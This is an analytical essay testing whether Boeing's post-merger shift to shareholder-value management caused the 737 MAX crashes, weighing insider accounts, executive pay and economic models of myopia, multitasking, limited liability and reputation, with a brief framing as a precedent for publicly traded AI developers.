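# Boeing's turn to shareholder-value management as a precedent for safety-critical firms

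## The claim about Boeing and the events behind it

Boeing is an American manufacturer of airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft. William Boeing founded it in Seattle in 1916, and for decades it had a reputation as a company where engineers made the important decisions. In 1997 it merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas. In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

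Many economists, journalists and former Boeing employees connect the merger with the crashes. They argue that after 1997 Boeing turned to shareholder-value management, in which a company measures its success mainly by its share price and its payouts to shareholders. The financialization explanation is the claim that this change caused Boeing's safety failures.

The question now matters for AI developers because some, such as Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, are publicly traded, and their products could harm people who never bought them. If shareholder-value management weakened safety at Boeing, those companies and their regulators have a precedent to study. They risk guarding against the wrong thing if the crashes had other causes.

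### From the merger to the door-plug blowout

The merger agreement between Boeing and McDonnell Douglas is dated 14 December 1996. Boeing's *Joint Proxy Statement/Prospectus* presented it to shareholders in July 1997. The merger took effect on 1 August 1997, and Boeing (1997) valued it at $16.3 billion. Philip Condit remained Boeing's chairman and chief executive. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president of the combined company.

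In March 2001 Boeing said it would move its headquarters away from Seattle, the home of its airliner business, and on 10 May it chose Chicago. Its stated aims were to cut costs and to put its three divisions on a more equal footing, according to CNN Money's *Boeing chooses Chicago* (2001). Site Selection (2001) reported that Condit also wanted distance between headquarters and the divisions so that head-office staff could concentrate on new lines of business. About 200 employees started work in the Chicago building on 4 September.

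Boeing's next all-new airliner was the 787 Dreamliner, a program that began in 2003. To save money, management had suppliers develop critical components, but many of them could not do it. As a result, the program ran three years late and $25 billion over budget, according to Catchpole (2020) in *The forces behind Boeing’s long descent*. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fire incidents. The House Transportation Committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), treated the battery incidents as a forerunner of the 737 MAX's problems, because accident investigators had found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional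 inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

In December 2010, while the 787 was still in difficulty, Boeing's main competitor in large airliners, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's product in the same market, for airliners smaller than the 787, was the 737, a design from the 1960s. Boeing could replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft or fit it with new engines. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion.

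In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. On 20 July, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to buying 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines. On 30 August, Boeing launched the re-engined version, the 737 MAX, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

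The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and it began carrying passengers in May. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The grounding was still in force when the House committee reported 18 months later.

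Another failure followed in January 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. The four bolts that should have held it in place were missing (*As Boeing Cracks, Is It Capitalism or Kafka?*, Dollars & Sense, 2024).

### The chief executives

The dates below, except Greg Smith's, come from Boeing's *Aerospace Leaders*, a company history. Air Cargo News' *Boeing makes changes at the top* (2019) reported that Smith, Boeing's finance chief, filled in for three weeks.

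| Chief executive | Term | Events during the term |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Condit | April 1996 to December 2003 | Merger, move to Chicago, start of the 787 program |
| Harry Stonecipher | December 2003 to March 2005 | 787 development |
| James Bell (interim) | March to July 2005 | 787 development |
| James McNerney | July 2005 to July 2015 | 787 delays and grounding, decision to re-engine the 737 |
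| Dennis Muilenburg | July 2015 to December 2019 | 737 MAX certification, both crashes, grounding |
| Greg Smith (interim) | December 2019 to January 2020 | 737 MAX grounding continues |
| David Calhoun | January 2020 to August 2024 | Headquarters move to Virginia, door-plug blowout |
| Kelly Ortberg | Since August 2024 | Early work on a possible new jet |

Ortberg still held the post in July 2026, when *New Boeing aircraft development hampered by backlog of existing orders, says CEO* (Compton, 2026) reported on that early work.

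Boeing's list of chief executives fits poorly with the popular story that managers from McDonnell Douglas took over the company from the inside. Stonecipher did come from McDonnell Douglas and was president for years after the merger, but he was chief executive for only 15 months. Condit, who announced the turn to shareholder value, had joined Boeing as an aerodynamics engineer in 1965 and led the team that launched the 777 airliner. He resigned in December 2003 during investigations of a Pentagon deal for tanker aircraft, and The Seattle Times' *Boeing chairman, CEO Phil Condit resigns* (2003) reported his admission that recent events had played a part.

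*Boeing's long fall, and how it might recover*, a 2024 Seattle Times analysis republished in The Spokesman-Review, gives a different origin for Boeing's turn to shareholder value. Stonecipher and McNerney had both worked at General Electric under Jack Welch, then the executive American business most admired, for cutting costs and raising the share price. On this account, Boeing took up a fashion that was spreading through corporate America, and the merger was one way it reached the company. The economist William Lazonick goes further, saying in remarks republished by the Institute for New Economic Thinking that the aim of maximizing shareholder value is "built into the structure of these companies".

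### The explanation in its proponents' terms

Lazonick and a fellow economist, Mustafa Erdem Sakinç, set out an early and detailed version of this claim in The American Prospect in May 2019, two months after the second crash. They argued that senior executives' dedication to profits and stock returns led to management decisions that "contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes". From 2014, a significant part of the executives' long-term pay depended on how Boeing's total shareholder return compared with that of 24 other companies.

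Much of the argument concerns buybacks. When a company buys back its own shares, it gives cash to the shareholders who sell and spreads its profit over fewer remaining shares. A company with a profit of $100 million and 50 million shares earns $2 a share. If it buys back 5 million of them, the same profit comes to $2.22 a share, although the business has not improved. Boeing spent tens of billions of dollars on buybacks, and Lazonick and Sakinç suggested that the money could have paid for an all-new aircraft without the instability that MCAS was meant to correct. They did not claim that the money would have gone to a new aircraft, and they wrote that the reasons Boeing never built one needed further investigation.

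Lazonick and Sakinç also pointed to delegated certification, a system the FAA has long relied on, in which a manufacturer's own employees do safety approvals on the regulator's behalf. An engineer who does this work at Boeing answers to the FAA on safety but depends on Boeing for a salary and a career. They cited press reports that managers had used their power as employers to restrict the engineers' analysis.

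According to Catchpole, Boeing had largely avoided buybacks before its merger with McDonnell Douglas, which had pursued them eagerly, but within a year of the merger they were central to Boeing's strategy. Stonecipher pressed for a profit margin of 7 percent after tax, a level Boeing had not reached since the 1970s. Cost-cutting then damaged the 787 program, which pushed Boeing's leaders toward re-engining the 737 in 2011. In Catchpole's account, the failure of an earlier cost-saving plan left Boeing in no condition to start a new aircraft, whereas in Lazonick and Sakinç's, payouts to shareholders may have taken the money for one. Both explanations could be true, but they need different evidence.

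Current and former Boeing employees gave the House committee's staff similar views. They said that the accounting judgments of business executives had gradually displaced engineering, and that schedules and costs had come to drive the airliner programs. They were complaining about safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether employees raise hazards and whether managers act on them. The committee's staff attributed the idea that the merger had set the stage for the crashes to these employees and to outside observers. The staff's own summary of the causes listed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

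Other proponents make broader claims. Aboulafia, whom the Spokesman-Review analysis quotes, traces Boeing's fall to a quarter of a century ago, when its leaders put shareholders' interests above all others. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor treats Boeing as one example of a general fault. Her *Will Boeing crash ‘shareholder value’?* (2024) argues that managers must constantly weigh money against product safety, working conditions and much else, and that a share price is too crude a guide for this. Shareholders can also sell when something goes wrong, which gives them little reason to pay for a slow repair.

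### Four links to test separately

These accounts vary in how much they blame on shareholder-value management, from a contribution to something close to the whole cause. All of them depend on a chain with four links:

1. **Goals.** After the merger, Boeing's leaders gave more weight to the share price and payouts to shareholders.
2. **Resources.** The new goals altered budgets, schedules or staffing.
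3. **Decisions.** The altered budgets, schedules or staffing led people at Boeing to make worse decisions about safety.
4. **Accidents.** Those decisions caused the crashes.

A chain of this kind is less likely to be true than it seems when told as a story. If each of the four links is 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain is only about 41 percent likely (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

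The claim about goals can be tested against company statements, interviews with executives and the rules for their pay, and the evidence for it is strong. When Boeing (2001) announced the departure from Seattle, Condit promised to move money and people to the opportunities that "maximize shareholder value". Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". But executives of listed companies say such things to please investors, so a full test would also look at what Boeing said and rewarded before 1997. Knowing the company's goal is also not enough to establish where the money went. Two years after Condit's promise, Boeing began the 787, an expensive new aircraft of the kind that critics say shareholder-minded managers refuse to build.

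The evidence on resources comes from accounts, staffing records, supplier contracts and program schedules. These record what Boeing spent, but it is hard to know what it would have spent under other goals. In 2011, for example, Boeing decided against a new design when it was about to lose American Airlines as a customer. Any manufacturer in that position might have preferred the quicker and cheaper aircraft, whatever its leaders thought of shareholders. Boeing had also stopped share buybacks in 2009 and did not resume them until 2013. Lazonick and Sakinç can reply that it had spent heavily on buybacks from 2004 to 2008, when the need to replace the 737 was already clear.

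Evidence about Boeing's safety decisions comes from internal emails, engineers' testimony, staff surveys and certification files. The House Transportation Committee found, for instance, that a Boeing engineer had raised concerns about MCAS relying on a single sensor, and that the company never adequately addressed them. Such records can establish that someone gave a warning and what happened to it, but they seldom establish the motive. A wrong assumption about how fast pilots will react may come from a tight schedule or from an honest engineering mistake, and the records can look the same in both cases. Even proof of budget cuts wouldn't settle the question, because a company can cut a great deal without cutting safety work.

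Accident investigators can use flight recorders and wreckage to test whether particular decisions caused the crashes. A company may make many poor safety decisions that play no part in a given accident, and an accident usually has several causes, some of them outside the manufacturer. On the day before the Lion Air crash, for example, a different crew on the same aircraft met the same fault and regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer trim, but the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. Investigators can trace such events minute by minute, but they are much less able to connect them to a change of goals two decades earlier, so a sound accident report can settle the last link without settling the other three.

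Comparisons with other companies and statistical studies of many companies test whether firms under heavier shareholder pressure have more accidents, often without observing the steps between the pressure and the accidents. A clear pattern would make the explanation more believable for Boeing by showing that shareholder pressure does lead to accidents at some firms, but it could not establish that this happened at Boeing.

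## How pressure on the share price could reduce safety, in theory

Four economic models and one theory from safety research are relevant to whether pressure on the share price can make a company less safe. None of them is about Boeing. They describe how a company's goals could change its budgets and safety decisions, but their predictions differ. One predicts that a company's interest in its own value protects quality.

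### A safety budget of $100 million

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer can spend an extra $100 million a year on inspections, testing and engineers' time. The money cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and an accident would cost the company $20 billion. The expected saving is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. An owner who wants the company to be worth as much as possible spends the money and comes out $100 million a year ahead on average. (At an AI company the main cost of safety might be a delayed release, but the comparison would work the same way.)

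A manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings has an incentive to refuse the safety spending. Refusing it raises this year's profit by $100 million, and the chance of an accident this year is still only 2 percent. Over five years the chance is about 10 percent without the spending and 5 percent with it, so the manager will probably have moved on before anything goes wrong. This is myopia, which hurts shareholders by giving up long-run company value to improve the results investors see now.

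Now suppose that the accident still does $20 billion of damage but the company bears only $8 billion, while victims, airlines and taxpayers bear the rest. The company's expected saving falls to $80 million, which is less than the safety budget costs, so even a patient owner won't fund it. Shareholders gain $20 million a year on average from that choice, and outsiders lose $120 million. The outsiders' loss is external harm, meaning damage that the company does not pay for. An owner will fund the safety budget only if they expect the company to bear more than $10 billion of the damage.

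In both cases society is $100 million a year worse off, and an accident investigator would find the same missing inspections. However, shareholders have a financial reason to stop the myopic manager but not the patient owner.

### Why myopia can survive in a well-informed market

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can behave myopically, cutting useful spending, even when they do not mislead investors. Many economists doubted that such myopia could last. They reasoned that investors who know about the cuts will mark the shares down, so a manager who cares about the share price should have no reason to make them. The economist Michael Jensen argued that myopia arises when managers own too little stock or misunderstand what determines its price.

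In Stein's model, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly due to luck, and investors see only the total. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by skipping an investment that would have earned more than the company's cost of capital. Investors cannot see the borrowing, but they can work out how much a manager in that position would borrow and subtract that amount from reported earnings.

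Managers can have a reason to skip useful spending even when investors expect them to and adjust for it. Suppose investors expect every manufacturer to skip $100 million of useful spending, so they subtract that amount from each company's reported earnings. A manager who spends the money anyway reports lower earnings, and investors still subtract $100 million. They conclude that the business is weaker than it is, and the share price falls. Shareholders would do better if no manager skipped useful spending and investors subtracted nothing, but then any single manager could gain by skipping a little. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

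In equilibrium, managers borrow until the last extra dollar of earnings this year costs the following amount next year:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here b is the amount borrowed, r is the discount rate, π is the weight managers put on today's share price, and α is how strongly current earnings move investors' forecasts. If π is zero, the cost is 1 + r, which is what a patient owner would accept. With r at 10 percent, π at 0.1 and α at 0.5, managers would give up about $1.83 next year for one more dollar now, and would turn down an investment with an 80 percent return.

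Managers give more weight to today's share price when they fear a takeover, need to issue new shares or receive pay that depends on the stock. Current earnings are also a better guide to the future of a mature company than to that of a start-up whose product does not yet exist, so Stein expects more myopia at mature companies.

The theory depends on the cuts being hard for investors to see. Stein expects managers to protect spending on factories and equipment, which investors can find in the accounts, and to cut spending that looks like ordinary operating cost. Inspections and engineers' time probably fall into the second group. This makes the theory hard to test, because a company's accounts may look healthy while its safety work shrinks. A rise in the share price when a company announces a new project doesn't refute the theory either, because myopic managers approve only unusually profitable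 projects, and announcing these should raise the price.

Bebchuk and Stole (1994), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, found that managers under short-term pressure invest too much, rather than too little, when investors can see the spending but not how productive it is. A company might then overspend on safety measures that investors notice, though these need not be the ones that prevent accidents. Shareholder impatience is also not enough on its own to cause underinvestment. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, a trader can profit from a long-term investment as soon as the share price reflects it, without waiting for it to pay off.

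### Rewarding what a company can measure

The managers in Stein's model know they are sacrificing value, but safety can also suffer when nobody means to cut it, because bonuses change what employees pay attention to. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides limited attention between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The employee likes some work for its own sake and will do a certain amount for a fixed salary. The job is worthless to the employer if the employee completely neglects the unmeasured task.

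Under these assumptions, any bonus for the measured task makes the employee give it all their attention. On a fixed salary, the employee doesn't mind how their time is divided between tasks and will follow instructions. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for an employee who is indifferent to risk. Critics of paying teachers by test scores likewise warn that teachers will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach what the test covers instead.

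Safety is an extreme case of a task that is hard to measure. In the safety-budget example, the chance of a year without an accident is 99 percent if the company spends the money and 98 percent if it doesn't. An employer therefore learns almost nothing from a clean record about whether staff did the safety work, but can see costs and late deliveries every month.

The result weakens if the two tasks help each other. A factory that fits parts correctly the first time may be both faster and safer, so a bonus for output could help with both. Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found it best to give the easily measured work to one employee, with stronger bonuses, and the rest to another. This suggests that an engineer who approves a design on the regulator's behalf should not also have a bonus that depends on the delivery date.

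Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same reasoning to whole companies, which must choose between raising sales and raising profit margins. Investors' emphasis can shift between the two. Pressure on the share price may therefore be pressure to grow rather than to cut costs, and hurried growth can also crowd out safety work.

### When the company does not pay for all the harm

Even a company with patient managers may neglect safety if it would not have to pay for all the damage it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident has probability p(x) and does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. But a risk-neutral company with assets y can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y. Because y is smaller than h, it spends too little on care. It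 may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

Whether the company spends money on safety can depend on the legal rule, for example if victims of the aircraft accident could collect at most $8 billion in total. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever it causes an accident. Its expected yearly cost is $180 million with the safety budget ($100 million plus 1 percent of $8 billion) and $160 million without it, so it does not spend the money. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Spending the $100 million removes the liability, so the company spends it.

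That advantage requires courts to know what proper care was, which is hard with a complicated aircraft. It also depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort that doesn't reduce the company's assets. For care that costs money, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* derives the opposite ranking of the two rules.

Shavell's model has no stock market, so a family firm with the same assets would make the same choice. Shareholder-value management could still matter by removing managers who had been spending more than the owners wanted. Terry (2022) describes something similar in research and development, where managers enjoy running large research programs and spend more on them than is best for the company. Short-term pressure reduces that spending, and society loses because much of the benefit of research goes to outsiders. If Boeing's engineers once spent more on safety than shareholders would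 have chosen, a turn to shareholder value could have served shareholders and still put passengers at greater risk.

### The argument that reputation protects quality

An accident can cost a company more than compensation, because customers may leave. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a company honest. In their model, managers care only about money, and buyers cannot judge quality before a purchase or go to court. If a company cheats one buyer, all buyers find out and stop buying anything from it whose quality they cannot check.

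The threat of losing customers does not deter cheating in an ordinary competitive market. If the price just covers a company's costs, and the company can recover those costs by closing down, it loses nothing when its customers leave. It keeps its promises only if it earns a premium on future sales that is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A premium of $200 million a year, lasting forever, is worth $4 billion at an interest rate of 5 percent and $2 billion at 10 percent. A company also has a reason to keep its promises if it owns factories and brands that it cannot resell, because it loses their value if customers leave. The threat fails if everyone knows when the company will close, since it then has no future sales to protect in its last period, and buyers who foresee this stop trusting it earlier.

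In the safety-budget example, lost orders might add $3 billion to the $8 billion that the company already bears. That raises the expected saving to $110 million, so a patient owner spends the money. The best theoretical argument against the financialization explanation is that a company managed for long-run value has good reason to protect its reputation.

Reputation probably protects quality less well for aircraft than for hamburgers. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers discover bad quality by the next purchase, but a weakness in an airliner can stay hidden for years. MacLeod's review of this literature found that the mechanism's efficiency depends heavily on the kind of good. Reputation also does little to protect people who are not customers, since they have no orders to withdraw. Its protection also weakens when managers think mainly about this year's earnings, because they put a low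 value on future price premiums. Klein and Leffler allow that government standards may be cheaper than relying on reputation where contracts are hard to enforce and cheating is very profitable.

### Drift that nobody chooses

The economic models all describe people who weigh costs and benefits. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that major accidents seldom begin with such a calculation. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organization working within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload, and loss of control over the hazard. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move daily practice toward loss of control.

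Backup protections hide a gradual loss of safety. When a system has several defenses, a shortcut that breaches one of them usually has no visible effect, so people conclude that the shortcut is harmless. Meanwhile, other departments may be weakening the remaining defenses. Rasmussen's main example is the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability, while time pressure and a transfer to a different port had changed how the crew docked. Different people made these decisions at different times, and none of them could see how all the decisions combined.

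Gradual drift fits Boeing employees' complaints about schedules and costs better than a single decision to sacrifice safety does. But drift is almost too easy to use as an explanation for one company's accident, because an investigator can find weakened safeguards after nearly any disaster. It also doesn't require shareholders, since Rasmussen counts the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet state power plant, as a case of drift.

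### Conditions and remedies

| Model | Less safety | More safety | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Investors cannot see safety cuts and managers care about today's share price | Not in this model; possible if investors see the spending but not its value | Managers care only about long-run earnings |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Bonuses reward output, and unmeasured safety work competes for the same attention | Rewarded work also makes safety work easier | Pay is fixed |
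| Shavell | The company's assets are smaller than the possible harm | The company has more assets at stake | Assets cover all the harm |
| Klein and Leffler | The gain from cheating exceeds the value of future premiums | Future premiums are large and buyers detect cheating quickly | Buyers can judge quality before they buy |
| Rasmussen | Cost and workload pressure persist and the safety limits are hard to see | Staff can see the limits and learn to work near them | Constant safety campaigns offset the pressure |

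Myopia and external harm call for different remedies. A board can treat myopia by paying managers on results many years ahead. Better information for investors may also help. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, found that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves. Neither measure would help when the company bears only $8 billion of a $20 billion loss. Even a patient owner would decline to spend $100 million to save the company an expected $80 million. The legal scholar Mark Roe (2022) makes this argument about climate change. He expects longer stock-market horizons to have little or no effect on it, and worries that pursuing them distracts politicians from measures such as a carbon tax.

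External harm calls for rules that either make the company pay for the damage or directly require precautions. Compulsory insurance can make the company pay if the premium reflects the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and that requiring companies to hold minimum assets can shut out some that ought to operate. Direct regulation avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster, but it works only as well as the regulator understands the technology.

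These rules do not prevent myopia by themselves, because making the company liable for the full $20 billion does not change the incentives of a manager who expects to leave before the accident. The outcome also makes it hard to tell which problem a company had. If shareholders lose heavily in a crash, the manager may have been myopic, or the gamble may have been profitable for shareholders on average but failed this time. Better evidence is what managers knew about the risk when they set the budget, and how much of the loss they expected the company to bear.

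## What insiders and staff surveys say about the change of management

Employees, executives and investors described a change in Boeing's management long before the 737 MAX crashes. Their accounts are the main evidence that the company's leaders adopted new goals after the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Surveys of Boeing staff, which began in 1996, also measured morale and pressure at work.

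### McDonnell Douglas executives at Boeing

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, but many Boeing employees came to feel that McDonnell Douglas had taken over, and they joked that it had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. NW Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011) reported that most top executives and directors after the merger seemed to have come from McDonnell Douglas, though this is an impression rather than a count. The merger made two McDonnell Douglas leaders, Harry Stonecipher and John McDonnell, Boeing's largest individual shareholders, according to Lean Blog's *Book Review* (2007) on John Newhouse's history of Boeing and Airbus.

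Stonecipher's own influence is better documented. As Boeing's president he gathered daily cash-flow reports and urged his colleagues to pay more attention to financial data, according to The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002). He also pressed for new top managers in the airliner division, and in a 1998 speech he called Boeing's culture "arrogant" and "insular". Investors approved, and one fund analyst said that Boeing had brilliant engineers but sometimes seemed not to care about the shareholder.

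Stonecipher also had reasons for cutting costs that had little to do with the share price. Soon after the merger, backlogs in airliner production cost Boeing $3 billion. Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues (2010) are very critical of Stonecipher in *Rough Landings*, but even they accept that Boeing had become "somewhat bloated" and had to change quickly to compete. A family owner or a government would probably have demanded tighter cost control too.

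In speeches and interviews in 1997 and 1998, Stonecipher said that Boeing would stop selling aircraft at no profit and would aim for double-digit margins. According to Crosscut's *The burden of the 787* (2011), he told a Seattle Rotary meeting in 1998 that employees had to "quit behaving like a family and become more like a team", and that people who didn't perform would not stay on it. The House Transportation Committee printed the rest of his 2004 remark about running Boeing like a business, in which he said that it was a great engineering firm, "but people invest in a company because they want to make ...".

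The full remark is stronger evidence about goals than the half that critics usually repeat, because in it Stonecipher gave investors as the reason for the change. It is weaker evidence about safety, which he did not mention. He was also an executive taking credit for the change, and may have overstated his role in it.

Employees told a similar story. One told Grunberg and his colleague Sarah Moore that the newcomers were "mainly finance guys" who cut through Boeing's people "like a knife through butter", according to KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (2015). That description doesn't fit Stonecipher, who had a physics degree and had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business.

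### The engineers' strike and the move to Chicago

When Boeing's engineers went on strike in 2000, picketers outside headquarters put a sign reading "Harry's Office" on a portable toilet, and veteran workers accused Harry Stonecipher of putting short-term profits ahead of investment. A federal mediator in the strike privately compared the merger to "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts, according to the journalist Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind* (extract published by WTTW). Strikers are not neutral witnesses, and the mediator's remark was published only in 2021, after the crashes. Dumez (2022), in *Comment Boeing est parti en vrille*, praised Robison's reporting but found that a lack of rigor in the analysis weakened some of the book's conclusions.

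The next year Boeing moved its headquarters to Chicago, partly to distance head-office staff from the divisions. Critics see that distance as the problem. In a 2019 Atlantic article, the journalist Jerry Useem traces Boeing's path to disaster to the flight that revealed the new location (summarized in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *The long-forgotten flight that sent Boeing off course*, 2019). The Seattle Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review concluded that the move only distanced leaders from workers.

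Engineers have given less direct testimony about losing access to executives than these verdicts suggest. The most detailed account of an insider trying to reach Boeing's leaders comes from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, to recommend a temporary halt to production because he believed exhausted staff were making mistakes and could build hazards into the aircraft. He got a meeting more than five weeks later, after sending another email. Pierson told the House committee that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and the whole board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board never answered.

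Pierson's account does little to show that the move to Chicago was to blame. The manager who refused to stop production worked in the airliner division, and Pierson wrote in an email to Boeing's lawyers that they had said leaders in Chicago knew about the factory's problems. His account is better evidence that a manager gave profit as a reason for rejecting a safety warning. Only Pierson has described the conversation, and he did so after the crashes, but his emails from 2018 confirm that he gave the warning. He had no part in designing the 737 MAX and did not know about the flaws in MCAS.

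A Seattle Times article from September 2018, which the House committee quoted, gives similar evidence without the benefit of hindsight. It reported that some work groups at Renton had asked their managers about stopping the lines to catch up on unfinished aircraft. Managers said this was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's stock price. This is unusually direct evidence that the share price came up in decisions about factory work. But the share price was one of three reasons, and a manufacturer with no outside shareholders would still have had airlines waiting for their aircraft.

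### Methods from General Electric

Stonecipher spent 27 years at General Electric (GE). McNerney had been a candidate to succeed Jack Welch as GE's head, and Calhoun was also a former GE executive. The Spokesman-Review analysis describes these men as followers of Welch, who treated experienced engineers and machinists as expendable. Boeing demanded price cuts from its suppliers every year, which pushed some into ruinous cost-cutting. It also brought forward advance payments from airlines to beat Wall Street's forecasts each quarter, a practice that resembles the borrowing in Stein's model.

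McNerney also wanted cheaper, less adventurous aircraft programs. He said that "the more-for-less world will not let you pursue moonshots". In *How to fix Boeing, according to a former Airbus technology chief*, Eremenko (2024) interprets this remark as a further step away from engineering. Eremenko does not think that shareholder value and a strong safety culture are incompatible, but he thinks the damage comes when employees believe that shareholders gain at the expense of the staff, the product or the company's long-term mission.

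GE's influence can't be the whole explanation, because two of the chief executives most closely involved, Condit and Muilenburg, had made their careers at Boeing. If they managed the way Stonecipher and McNerney did, they either learned it from those two or responded to the same incentives.

### Executive pay

Pay is the most obvious of those incentives. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. With options on 100,000 shares at $50 each, an executive gains $3 million if the price rises to $80. If the price falls to $20, the options are worthless, but the executive loses no money of their own. Executives with options therefore gain a lot when the share price rises and are protected from much of the loss when it falls.

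Boeing's chief executives were highly paid in this period. McNerney had earned at least $239 million by the time he retired, according to research by William Lazonick and a colleague cited in Duggan's *Boeing Hijacked by Shareholders and Execs!* (Dollars & Sense, 2021). He has a pension of $3.9 million a year, according to The Spokesman-Review. Muilenburg received $72 million in 2018 and 2019, the years of the crashes, and left with a further $81 million in stock-based pay. These sums suggest that Boeing's executives bore little of the cost of a disaster, which is one of the conditions for myopia.

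Calhoun stood to receive $7 million for returning the 737 MAX to service. The bonus was indirectly tied to safety, since regulators had to approve the aircraft before it could fly. But a board can easily see whether an aircraft is back in service and has much more trouble judging how thorough the repair was. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus of this kind draws effort toward the visible part of the job.

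Stock-based pay need not harm safety. Eremenko cites a Harvard Business School case study of an industrial company, owned by the private equity firm KKR, that gave shares to all its employees, including hourly workers. Profit margins rose and the rate of safety incidents halved. A single company can't establish a general effect, and factory injuries are easier to notice than design flaws. But the example suggests that the effect of share ownership depends on who owns the shares and what they can see of the work.

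The pay figures show that executives had a financial motive, but they do not prove that any executive made a particular decision for money. The leaders of many large American companies had the same motive, and most of those companies do not make anything as dangerous as an airliner.

### Whether the merger was the turning point

Some economists who blame shareholder-value management give the merger a smaller role. In *Running It Like a Business*, Mustafa Erdem Sakinç dates the change to the early 1990s, several years before McDonnell Douglas executives arrived, and attributes it to a large increase in stock-based pay for top managers. Duggan thinks the real cause was the stock-market bubble of 1997 to 2000, which encouraged executives to take money out of production and use it to raise the share price. She thinks the merger mattered mainly because it left Boeing as the only American maker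 of large airliners, with less reason to compete on quality.

Sakinç and Duggan disagree about timing. Duggan says that Boeing's executive pay has included stock options since 1998, which is too late to explain a change in the early 1990s. If either is right about the cause, pay contracts like these and a rising stock market would be enough to make a company end up like Boeing, even without a merger with a badly run rival.

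Other evidence places the start of the change before 1997. According to NW Labor Press, Greenberg and colleagues wrote that Boeing's reputation as an engineers' company lasted until the late 1980s. Deregulation then made airlines more careful about costs, and Airbus became a serious rival. From 1993, Boeing sent more than 1,500 executives, managers and other employees to Japan to study Toyota's production methods. Yet the old reputation survived the merger. In 2000, Useem wrote in Fortune that Boeing was an "association of engineers" that sometimes showed an almost willful disregard for financial realities. McMillan quotes the passage in *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*. Useem's article about the flight to Chicago appeared in 2019, after both crashes.

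Hindsight may have affected other accounts as well. In July 2004, *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing* (Carpenter, 2004) credited Stonecipher with restoring order after a series of contract scandals and noted that the share price had risen 30 percent. Few people would describe his leadership that way now. People may also remember the old Boeing too fondly. Crosscut pointed out that nostalgic employees tended to forget its bureaucracy, its bribery scandals and former chief executive T. Wilson's joke that about half the people at Boeing worked.

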